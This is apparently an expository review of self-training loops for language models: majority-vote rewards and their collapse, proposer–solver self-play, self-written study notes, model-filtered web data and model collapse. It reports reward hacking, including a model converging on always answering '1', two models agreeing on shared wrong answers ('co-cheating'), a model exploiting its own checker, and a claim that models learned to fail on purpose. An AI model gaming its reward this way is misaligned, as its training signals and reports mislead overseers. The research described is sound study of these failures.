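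A model that always answers "1" is perfectly consistent, so it earns the highest possible reward. The reward rose sharply as accuracy collapsed. Nothing suggests that the model would use the number in any other task, so it would be odd to say that it now believes every answer is 1. But a measure of confidence based on how often the model repeats an answer would be 100% on every question.

Why would an answer that wins on some questions spread to the rest? Ye and colleagues give an explanation based on the fact that all questions use the same weights. In a simplified version of the model, the score for giving answer $k$ to question $x$ is

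$$\ell_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's internal summary of the question and its reasoning, $w_k$ measures how well that summary fits answer $k$, and $b_k$ is a general inclination to give answer $k$ regardless of the question. Each time $k$ wins a vote, training raises $b_k$ a little, which makes $k$ more likely on every question. Suppose the model answers "1" 10% of the time on every question, and wins on a few questions multiply the odds of "1" by $e^{0.5}$ five times through $b_k$ alone. The model then answers "1" about 57% of the time on every question, and "1" wins nearly all the votes. Once all solutions agree, their rewards are equal, so the weights stop changing and training can't move the model away from that answer.

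Training normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty is summed over all the words of a solution, so a model that changes only its final answer incurs little penalty and still gets the full reward. In the experiments, the drift was concentrated in the answer, and the reasoning before it changed much more slowly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also declined, but later.

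He and colleagues looked for settings that avoid the collapse. They tried five rewards that a model can compute from its own output, including majority vote, and varied the batch size, the number of solutions, the randomness and the penalty for drifting. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and the most stable one they found lasted about 1,000 updates. Under settings that speed up the collapse, seven open models lasted between 14 and 195 updates, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of whether a model is worth training.

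Wrong majorities are also far more common on hard questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, had Qwen3-4B-Base answer each of 500 mathematics problems 64 times. The most frequent answer was wrong on a quarter of all the problems but on half of the 134 hardest. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also found that wrong majorities rose sharply from easier to harder collections. This is a problem for the main argument for the method, because the questions people can't supply answers to are presumably among the hardest. The evidence comes from open models of at most 14 billion parameters. Stronger models will have wrong majorities on different questions, though presumably still on those that are hard for them.

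### Wrong votes that still teach

Training a model on its own most frequent answers can improve its accuracy on other problems even when those answers are wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that its most frequent answer was nearly always wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During the first updates, one or two of the most frequent answers were correct. After 100 updates none were, and the model's solutions agreed with each other more and more. But its accuracy rose on two sets of competition problems it had not trained on.

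On the 32 training problems, the model clearly grew more confident in false answers, since the true answers were available for comparison. But it also improved elsewhere. In a smaller experiment with the probability-based reward, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems where the solution with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Two other problems then went from wrong to right. The same two had done so when the model trained on them directly, so their answers were probably easy to change.

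Wilson and colleagues argue that explaining how a wrong label can help requires looking at the whole batch of questions rather than at one question alone. Each question contributes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, and the algorithm adds up these gradients before it updates the model. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions. In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and on 82% of those the combined update still made the true answer more likely.

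Whether the wrong labels do harm therefore depends on how their arrows add up. For $B$ arrows of length 1, with an average cosine of $\bar\rho$ between pairs (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated), the length of the sum is

$$\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\,\bar\rho\bigr)}.$$

If 76 wrong labels produce errors of length 1 in unrelated directions, most of the errors cancel and their sum is only about 8.7 long. The arrows from true labels tend to align slightly, with an average cosine of about 0.02 on the questions where the model's majority was right. 256 arrows with this cosine add up to a length of nearly 40, so the errors tilt the step by only about 12 degrees. If the 76 errors all pointed the same way, their sum would be 76 long, well above the sum from the true labels.

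To check this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, scored them in several ways, and compared the direction of each resulting update with that of the update from true labels. They flipped some labels at random and others by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Labels | Rewards that differ from the true ones | Cosine with the true-label update |
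|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | -0.13 |

The cosines are estimates for a very large batch, so some come out slightly above 1. Random errors in nearly a third of the rewards left the direction intact, while the same number of errors with a common cause reversed it. Majority vote's errors resembled random errors on all five models in the study.

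Wilson and colleagues conclude that majority vote should fail where many questions share an error. For example, a model that always forgets to count the last item in a range will make the same mistake on every counting problem in the batch, and the effects of those mistakes on training add up. They also expect problems when misconceptions are widely held, or when training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate.

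Even in their own runs, true labels ended ahead. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates with each kind of reward, on the same questions. Accuracy on single answers to the 500 test problems rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority vote and 26.2 with true labels. But the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority vote, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Most of the gain from majority vote therefore came from the model giving its most frequent answer more often. However, among the 66 hardest problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 had a correct one by the end, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model hadn't trained on any of these problems, so it must have learned something useful from others.

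### Why early gains and later collapse can both be real

The two sets of results cover different lengths of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps with 256 questions each, while Shafayat and colleagues saw the decline begin after several hundred steps with 16 questions each. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, for their own model, the common signal begins to outweigh the noise in a batch at 37 to 50 questions, which is more than Shafayat and colleagues used. The threshold may be different for another model, and larger batches delayed the collapse in other experiments without preventing it, so batch size can only be part of the explanation.

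A more important reason may be that the errors change as training goes on. At first the model is wrong about different questions in different ways, and its errors cancel. Once a single answer such as "1" starts to become the most frequent on several questions for no good reason, those errors share a direction, which is the general inclination $b_k$ in Ye and colleagues' account. The errors then add up, and this is exactly the condition under which, by the batch argument, training should fail. Wilson and colleagues may have observed the start of this process. Over nine successive updates, the errors accumulated slightly faster than independent ones would have, though still far more slowly than the signal from true labels. Ye and colleagues studied the collapse itself and found that bias in the current model explained it better than random noise did. Nobody has yet measured how much the errors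 have in common throughout a single run, from the first update to the collapse, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

He and colleagues trained one model for 600 updates on problem sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, although it saw each of the 32 hundreds of times, but collapsed with 512 or more. This seems to contradict the prediction that repeating the same questions does harm. A likely reason is that on a small set the model soon gives each question one fixed answer, after which the rewards no longer differ and training no longer changes the model. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still vary, and giving the same answer to every question is an easy way to make them consistent. Consistent with this explanation, after 600 updates the model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from the original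 as the one trained on 32.

Some of the gain from training on wrong majority answers probably came from models learning to finish a solution, which doesn't show that they got better at mathematics. A base model (one without later training as an assistant) loses many points because it rambles, stops early or puts its answer where the scoring program can't find it. Any reward that favours complete solutions with a readable answer will correct this, even if the answers are wrong. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, and both their own training runs and He and colleagues' experiment with 32 problems used Qwen models.

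### Better labels, or less use of them

The simplest change is to keep the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, stored the results, and trained on those. The model could then no longer raise its reward by moving towards a uniform answer, because the stored labels didn't change with it. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of the changing vote. But a fixed label can still be wrong, as in the example with the 55% share, and the model will learn it just as thoroughly as a correct one.

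Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the update that true labels would have given. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier, more favorable finding, because theirs concerns the value of a single step and the earlier one concerns the outcome of a long run. Fixed labels may teach more slowly but also be safer to train on for a long time.

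Shafayat and colleagues tried two other precautions. First, they stopped training at the peak, which they could locate using true answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems. Second, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, picked by how strongly the model's answers agreed. This prevented the collapse through three passes over the data, and the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on the whole set with true labels. However, this method leaves out the problems from which the model has most to learn.

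The studies of three more elaborate remedies report averages over several benchmarks. Each row compares plain majority vote with one remedy on the same tests, but the tests differ between remedies, so the rows can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Model | Majority vote | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining when votes are split | Qwen2.5-3B | 33.1% | 34.7% |
| Abstaining when votes are split | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.6% | 49.3% |
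| Leaving the answer out of the update | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| Leaving the answer out of the update | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 43.3% |
| Checking solutions with code | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Checking solutions with code | Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 67.9% |

Yan and colleagues' abstention rule accepts the winner only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. The 55 to 45 split in the example fails the second condition, so the model would not learn the wrong answer, but a 60 to 40 split would pass. When there is no acceptable winner, the method can still penalise answers that are both rare and reached with unusual uncertainty, on the grounds that bad answers are easier to recognise than good ones.

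Most of the large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one benchmark, Minerva, where plain majority vote peaked at 14.5% before it broke down and the new method reached 41.6%. Without Minerva, the gain is about three points. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where majority vote did not break down, the new method did slightly worse on Minerva, scoring 29.5% compared with 31.6%. These results are consistent with the rule mainly protecting against collapse and lowering accuracy when there is none, since a model that abstains also discards some correct votes.

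Ye and colleagues keep the majority vote but change what the model learns from it. Their method excludes the words of the final answer from the weight update, so the reward can only change the reasoning that leads up to the answer. This blocks the easiest way for the model to make its answers uniform. The method worked almost as well as training on true labels, which averaged 35.6% and 43.9% on the two models in the table. They also scored ordinary majority vote at its best point before the collapse, which favors it in the comparison.

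The method also rewards each answer in proportion to its share of the votes and adds a round of comparisons between pairs of solutions. Putting the answer back into the update while keeping these two changes lowered scores by about one point on each of the Qwen models, and the collapse returned. Giving the answer a quarter of its normal weight was still safe. At half weight, accuracy declined slowly, and at three quarters it fell quickly. Even with the answer left out of the update, the method still rewards the reasoning that leads to a mistake if most of the solutions contain it.

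Training can overturn a confident wrong majority only with information that the model's votes don't contain. Liao and colleagues get some of this information by running code. A language model turns each solution into a short program, a Python interpreter runs it, and a solution whose answer matches the output counts as more than one vote. Suppose 18 of 32 solutions give a wrong answer and 14 give the right one. If the code confirms five of the right solutions and one of the wrong ones, and each confirmed solution counts as three votes, the right answer wins 24 to 20.

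The gains from code checks were larger where wrong majorities are more common. The checks raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 95.0% to 95.2% on the easiest of five difficulty levels, and from 47.0% to 49.0% on the hardest. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or one and a half more problems out of 30. The check is only partly independent of the model. The interpreter's arithmetic doesn't depend on the model's beliefs, but the program comes from the solution, so if the solution rests on a misreading of the question, the program will probably contain the same misreading and confirm the wrong answer.

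Some tasks are so easy to check that a model can check its own answers without a tool. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the combination is hard, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. They rewarded the model for solutions it judged correct when asked to check them. Around the 200th update, the model began to exploit its own checker, and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. The base version, which lacked that training, succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried, so even on this task the result depended on how well the model could judge its own work.

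## Agents that write their own training questions

A model trained by majority vote supplies its own answers to questions that people wrote. In several systems from 2025 and 2026, a model writes the questions too. This appeals to developers of search agents, who would otherwise need thousands of questions with known answers, and harder ones as the agent improved. But the model that writes an answer may make the same mistake as the model that tries to match it.

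### A proposer and a solver

Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, start with two copies of the same language model. The proposer gets a document, can search for related ones, and writes a question together with an answer. The solver sees only the question and has to find the answer with the same search engine. It makes five attempts, and each one that matches the proposer's answer earns it a reward of 1. If $k$ of the five attempts match, the proposer earns

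$$r=\frac{5-k}{4}\ \text{ for } 0<k<5,\qquad r=0\ \text{ for } k=0 \text{ or } k=5,$$

plus a reward for correct formatting. The most valuable question is therefore one that the solver matches exactly once. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder questions to earn the same reward.

A model with three billion parameters trained this way averaged 32.6% on seven collections of factual questions. Search-R1, a similar agent trained on curated questions and answers, averaged 32.7%. With seven billion parameters, the scores were 37.2% and 38.4%. The smaller model improved in each of three rounds, but the larger one's score fell from 37.2% to 36.0% in the third, and further rounds brought little or no improvement.

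The solver's reward depends only on whether its answer matches the proposer's, and no step checks whether the proposer's answer is true. The proposer is prompted to base its answers on the retrieved text, and it earns no difficulty reward for questions where the solver never matches its answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that wrong and ambiguous answers still get through.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

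Suppose a document states that Edith Marsh began building the Harlow Bridge in 1931 and left in 1933, and that Tomas Reyl finished it in 1936. The proposer asks who was chief engineer when the bridge opened, and wrongly gives the answer as Marsh. The solver answers Reyl, which is correct, in four of five attempts and Marsh in the other. Only one attempt matches the proposer's answer, so the proposer gets the highest reward, as if it had written a hard but solvable question. The solver also learns to answer Marsh, because the algorithm that Yue and colleagues use gives the Marsh attempt a weight of +2 and each Reyl attempt a weight of -0.5.

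In the next round, the proposer uses the same document to ask where the engineer who completed the bridge was born, and gives Marsh's birthplace as the answer. The solver, which now connects Marsh with the opening, names that birthplace in three of five attempts. Its matches with the proposer's answers on this document have risen from one to three, which looks like progress, but its correct answers have fallen from four to at most two.

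Such a mistake can also earn the proposer more than a correct answer would. If each attempt matches the proposer's answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected reward for difficulty is

$$\tfrac{5}{4}\left[(1-p)-(1-p)^5\right].$$

The proposer earns about 0.12 for a correct answer that the solver matches 90% of the time. It earns nothing for a wrong answer that the solver never gives, so the rule filters out mistakes that only the proposer makes. But if the solver gives the same wrong answer a third of the time, the proposer earns 0.67, the most it can earn on average for any answer. If the solver gives that answer every time, the reward drops to zero and the proposer has to find other questions, but the solver keeps what it has learned.

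### Auditing the training run

In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this happens in practice. They ran the Dr. Zero loop for three rounds with two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. At every step they saved the source document, the proposer's answer and the solver's five answers. After training, GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model, worked out a reference answer from each document and judged the saved answers against it.

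Chen and colleagues call the result co-cheating, because the two models increasingly agree on shared errors and their reward improves without a matching improvement in correctness. They say the term doesn't imply intentional coordination. Their main measure is false agreement, the share of the solver's answers that match a wrong answer from the proposer. Between the first and third rounds, it rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for the smaller model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for the larger one.

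The opposite error also occurs, when the solver is right but gets no reward because the proposer is wrong. Write $A$ for the share of answers that match, $T$ for the share that are correct, $F$ for false agreement and $L$ for correct answers that went unrewarded. The answers that are both matching and correct make up $A-F$ of the total, and also $T-L$, so

$$A-T=F-L.$$

In the first round, $L$ was larger than $F$, and the training signal slightly understated the solver's accuracy. By the third round, the signal overstated accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the smaller model (71.0% matching, 66.9% correct) and by 6.3 points for the larger one. About one in twelve of the smaller model's matches rewarded a mistake, compared with about one in nine of the larger model's.

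Both models still improved a little on outside questions, from 38.4% to 40.0% and from 40.9% to 42.8%, so the shared errors evidently did not cancel the benefits of training. The audit doesn't follow the same question from round to round, so it can't show whether the solver became more confident in any particular false claim. GPT-6 Astra could settle only about 86% of the cases, and Chen and colleagues don't report comparing its verdicts with human ones.

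Chen and colleagues describe SearchMaster (Tan et al., 2026) as the closest parallel to their work, since it also diagnoses misleading signals in this kind of self-play. Chen and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether it matters which documents the solver has trained on when it scores the proposer's questions.

### Scoring with a solver that has not seen the source

To find out, they had differently trained solvers attempt the same 3,000 saved questions, which came with the proposer's answers. Everything else stayed the same.

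| Solver that attempted the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The standard solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A separate solver, trained on all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| A separate solver, with individual questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| A separate solver, trained only on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

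Using a separate solver made little difference by itself. Splitting the questions at random helped only slightly, because questions from one document could land in both halves. A solver that had learned about Marsh from one question could repeat the mistake on another. Putting all of a document's questions in the same half removed nearly all the false agreement. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 68.7% to 77.0% for the smaller model and from 71.7% to 86.8% for the larger one.

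This is the strongest evidence in the paper. Most of the shared errors must have come from wrong answers the solver had learned from the same source. If they had come mainly from what both models knew before this training, a solver trained on other documents should have made them too.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, CrossFit, builds this separation into the training loop. They divide the source documents into two groups, A and B, and train an auxiliary solver on each. Questions from group A go to the solver trained on group B, and vice versa, and the results determine the proposer's reward. The main solver still trains on all the questions. Statisticians use a similar method, cross-fitting, to avoid evaluating an estimate on the data that produced it, though Chen and colleagues don't claim its mathematical guarantees for their version.

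They also tried checking each question before training. The same model answers it three times with the document and three times without. If each set has a majority answer and the two majority answers match, that answer replaces the proposer's. Otherwise, they drop the question. The table shows the results after three rounds, with the smaller model's figure first.

| Training loop | False agreement | Proposer's answers that were correct | Accuracy on outside questions |
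|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.1% / 8.8% | 74.7% / 73.7% | 40.0% / 42.8% |
| Checking first | 5.7% / 7.2% | 74.7% / 77.0% | 40.7% / 43.6% |
| Cross-fitting | 3.0% / 3.7% | 81.9% / 85.1% | 48.8% / 51.2% |
| Both | 2.0% / 1.7% | 84.3% / 87.8% | 49.1% / 51.5% |

The proposer's answers became more accurate with cross-fitting, even though it doesn't check any of them, probably because a mistake no longer gains value when the solver learns it. Checking answers first helped less, and it needs six extra answers per question. Six answers from one model can all contain the same error, whether or not the model can see the document.

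The gain on outside questions is surprisingly large. Cross-fitting improved on the untrained models by more than ten points, compared with less than two for the standard loop. With 1,325 test questions, the difference is much too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but Chen and colleagues report no repeats of the full training runs, so it's unclear how much it varies from run to run. The audit that found the fall in false agreement covers only the answers that determine the proposer's reward, which come from the auxiliary solvers under cross-fitting. The main solver still trains on every wrong answer that gets through.

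False agreement also stayed well above the near-zero level in the replay. Chen and colleagues list related documents, overlapping web evidence and errors from the models' original training as possible causes. A lower rate could also mean that the loop had dropped difficult questions. They caution that false agreement is "not by itself a causal proof of exploitation", where exploitation means that training pushed the proposer towards errors the solver would repeat. The replay can't prove this either, because it held the questions fixed. The full runs give better evidence, because changing only the source of the proposer's reward made its answers more accurate.

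The auxiliary solvers increased the total computation by 72% for the smaller model and 79% for the larger. Training them half as much reduced these increases to 36% and 40%, and false agreement in the replay stayed almost the same.

### Harder questions and worse labels

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) trains a model without documents. One copy of the model, the Challenger, invents problems. Another, the Solver, labels them by majority vote among its own answers and trains on those labels. According to VentureBeat, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round but only 63% by the third, as the problems became harder. Huang acknowledged to the magazine that this decline is a fundamental problem for such systems.

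The fall in accuracy could come from harder problems, even if the models didn't teach each other errors. Suppose the Solver's majority answer is right on 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. If the share of easy problems falls from 63% to 10%, label accuracy falls from 79% to 63% with no change in the Solver's ability. Testing the first-round Solver on the third-round problems would help separate the two explanations. The labels were also checked against a strong language model such as GPT-4, which itself makes more mistakes on harder problems.

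When Yue and colleagues gave R-Zero a search tool, it averaged 25.6% on their seven collections, compared with 32.6% for Dr. Zero at the same model size. They attribute the difference largely to R-Zero's proposer, which tended to write simple questions that need a single search. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as ungrounded, unlike systems that take answers from documents or verify them by running code. The paper adds a few human examples to R-Zero's loop.

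A decline within a few rounds is not inevitable. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model for images and text that trained without outside data was still improving in its fifth round, when its average accuracy reached 56.6%. That figure comes from outside benchmarks and doesn't measure how many of the model's training labels were wrong. A single run could have both falling label accuracy, as in R-Zero, and rising benchmark scores, as in MM-Zero.

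### A model that writes its own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes text for its own training and an outside test determines which text was useful. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. The researchers train a copy of the model on the list, then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. In each of two rounds, they keep the best-scoring of five lists for each of 50 passages and train the model to write lists like those.

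Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update. Training it on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding implications the model had written itself raised it to 39.7%. After the model learned to write better lists of implications, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from lists by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. When one update covered 200 passages, accuracy was 43.8% with the better lists and 41.0% with lists the model wrote before it learned to improve them.

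In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer in 29 of 40 attempts, up from 8 before it learned to choose them. But the test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could solve with the best settings.

When the model updated itself on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. The reward did not penalise forgetting. Forgetting differs from entrenchment because a model can lose a true answer without adopting a false one.

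SEAL's reward depends on reference answers that come with each passage, which provide an outside check, but a narrow one. Each passage has about five questions, so a list of implications can score best even if it includes a false one that no question covers. Zweiger and colleagues don't report how many implications were false.

Passages without ready-made questions can't provide this reward, so the researchers suggest that the model could write its own test while the passage is still in its context. That would remove the outside check, because the model would base both its study notes and its test on one reading of the passage. A misreading could then appear in both. Most of the false agreement in Chen and colleagues' replay depended on a similar overlap between the sources of the training and the test.

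### Does the selection have to come from the environment?

Dodgson and colleagues would expect co-cheating, because they argue that a model and its judge or opponent tend to slide into "tacit cooperation". They cite only an earlier paper of their own for this claim. On their view, adding a second model therefore doesn't make up for a system's inability to judge its own data. They conclude that the signal that selects training data must lie outside the model, follow from what its actions do in the world, and be hard to manipulate.

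The standard Dr. Zero loop supports that claim, and R-Zero's falling label accuracy is consistent with it. Cross-fitting is evidence against the stronger claim that a model cannot select the questions. Its auxiliary solvers are models with the same origin as the proposer, and no environment confirms their answers, yet using them to score questions halved false agreement. The documents a judge has learned from therefore matter a great deal. Some false agreement remained, so an environmental signal might still work better, but none of these studies compares it directly with cross-fitting.

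SEAL succeeded with reference answers, which are outside the model but are not consequences of action in the sense Dodgson and colleagues intend. For many questions, no such consequence exists. Running a program can show whether code works, but the best available evidence of who finished the Harlow Bridge is a document, which a person or a model has to interpret.

Their disk-space experiment can't settle the matter, because no model in it selects the data. They trained three lines of Qwen2.5-7B, one run each, in a simulated network of computers. Each line went through 13 versions, and the lines differed only in which past records they trained on. The line that used all its records went from freeing 3.1% of the space to 16.6%, with more than half the gain in the first update. The line that used only the three latest batches went from 3.4% to 9.0%.

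The third line used the three batches with the best results, though the paper defines "best" in two different ways. It rose from 4.3% to 11.6% by its tenth version, then fell to 5.7% by the thirteenth. The fall began when one of its three batches changed, and a second model trained on the same combination did equally badly. All three lines had the same signal from the environment, so that signal was not enough to prevent a relapse, and the choice of which successes to keep also mattered.

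The researchers' record-keeping may have distorted the results in another way. As training went on, the models' code increasingly failed at the first attempt and worked only after correction. In the line that used all its records, first-attempt success rose from 11% to 55% and then fell to zero. Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to fail on purpose, because error messages gave them information. A simpler explanation may be that the models learned to write faulty first attempts because their training data contained so many of them. Every step of a successful run became a training example, including the failed attempts, so a run with two corrections produced five examples, while a run without errors produced three.

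## Models trained on what earlier models wrote or selected

The loops described so far each ran inside one project, but a slower loop connects a model to its successors. Developers use existing models to choose the web pages the next model learns from, and models also write a growing share of those pages. Meta, for example, filtered Llama 3's training text with a classifier. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), that classifier was trained on scores from Llama 2 70B, a model of the previous generation.

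### How a model filters the web

A web crawl holds far too many pages for a large model to read them all. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A large model reads a sample of pages and scores each one from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. A small classifier, with about 110 million parameters, learns to predict those scores.
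3. The classifier scores the whole crawl, and the developer keeps the pages that reach a threshold, often 3.

This is a case of choosing what to keep. A page below the threshold has no chance of being included, so the weighting that can correct police records wouldn't help here.

To see how much style affects the scores, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to preserve the information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores. For the best-known one, FineWeb-Edu, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of pages went from a score of two or less to at least three. But since a language model did the rewriting, the test doesn't show whether the classifiers favor Wikipedia's style or model-written text. Some of the rewritten pages may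 also have been clearer.

Part of the problem comes from the scores used to train the classifiers. Human annotators scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did with the same instructions. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Another common filter favours model-written text more directly. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the designers of DCLM, a large training collection, trained the filter to separate general web text from two kinds of good example: model-generated instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply. Training on model-written text can make a program favour such text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested Contriever, a program that ranks passages for a search engine. It favoured human text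 by 96.4 on the study's relative scale after training on human-written passages, but favoured model-written text by 49.7 after training on a model's version of the same collection.

The large model that supplies the first scores may also favour text like its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect, and whether the judges knew who had written the answers changed it by only about 8%. The preference may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge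 Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested Qwen-based judges of image descriptions and found a positive bias in nine of the twelve pairings of one model with another.

A filter's preference for style could change what a model learns about facts. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss a medical question. People wrote 900 of them, and 20% of those contain a certain error. An earlier model wrote the other 100, and 60% of those contain it, so the error is on 24% of all pages. A filter that prefers the model's style but can't recognise the error keeps 10% of the human pages and 30% of the model's. This leaves 90 human pages and 30 model pages, and 30% of these 120 pages contain the error. If the earlier model had made the error on only 5% of its pages, the same filter would have reduced the error's share from 18.5% to about 16%. A preference for model-like text therefore raises the share of pages with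 errors that models make more often than people do, and lowers it for errors that models make less often.

None of these studies trains a new model on the filtered pages and tests its beliefs, and direct evidence on that step seems scarce. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 35 models write comments on YouTube videos, and report that such comments remain usable after the filtering applied to training data, so model-written text can evidently get through. It is unclear whether a modest change in the balance of pages would change a model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues needed tens of thousands of documents, all in agreement, to implant a falsehood.

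### A rare fact under repeated copying

The best-known warning about models that learn from models is a 2024 *Nature* article by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who called the effect model collapse. As *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the result, when each model trains on the previous model's output, the rare parts of the original data disappear and the models drift towards a degenerate version of that data.

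This can happen even if every model learns the frequencies in its training text perfectly. Suppose a collection of 10,000 sentences about a medicine contains three that mention a rare side effect. A model learns from it and writes 10,000 new sentences, each of which has a 0.03% chance of mentioning the side effect. The next model learns only from those. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies chains of this kind, in which fitting and sampling alternate. The chance that the first new collection has no mention at all is

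$$\left(1-\frac{3}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 5\%.$$

Once a fact's mentions fall to zero, no later model can recover it. A fact that starts with three mentions has a 39% chance of being lost within five generations, 60% within ten and 76% within twenty. The average number of mentions stays at three because the fact tends to become more common in the chains where it survives. A fact that starts with 300 mentions is practically certain to survive twenty generations.

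Nobody selects anything in this example, and the result is ignorance more than entrenched belief. But a model that has never read about the side effect may well answer that the medicine has no side effects.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally discard the original data. They confirmed that models tend to collapse when each generation's output replaces that data. When they added the output to the original data instead, models of various sizes and designs did not collapse.

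The side effect shows why. If each generation adds 10,000 sentences and the developer deletes nothing, the three original mentions are always there. Each new batch also counts for less. Counting the original collection as the first, the $j$th batch makes up one part in $j$ of the total, so its random error adds only $1/j^2$ as much variance as it would if it replaced everything. Over infinitely many generations, this comes to at most

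$$\sum_{j=2}^{\infty}\frac{1}{j^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\approx 0.64$$

times the variance from a single replacement. The share of sentences that mention the side effect therefore moves less over all later generations together than it would in one generation of replacement.

This reasoning depends on errors being random, as likely to go up as down. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, and cites recent work in which biased selection of samples sped up collapse. Other researchers think the original warning was overstated. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses according to which the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

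### When somebody picks the outputs

Much of the model-made material online was selected from a larger set of outputs. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users picked this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when models train repeatedly on such picks.

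In their theory, a curator sees $K$ outputs of the current model and picks one, with a probability that rises with its reward $r(x)$, a measure of how much the curator likes it. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. If $K$ is large, the probability of each output changes from $p_t(x)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]}.$$

Repeated retraining therefore raises the average reward, as if the developer had trained the model to please the curator, although the model never receives a reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs. The change is slower when $K$ is small, because no output can become more than $K$ times as probable in one round.

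The theory doesn't distinguish between true and false. Suppose 10% of a model's statements on some subject repeat a false but appealing claim, and its appeal multiplies the odds of that claim by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, each time a curator selects from many candidates. The result depends heavily on what else goes into the training text:

| What each new model trains on | Share of the false claim after ten rounds |
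|---|---|
| Only the latest curated output | 94% |
| All earlier text plus the latest curated output | 25%, still rising |
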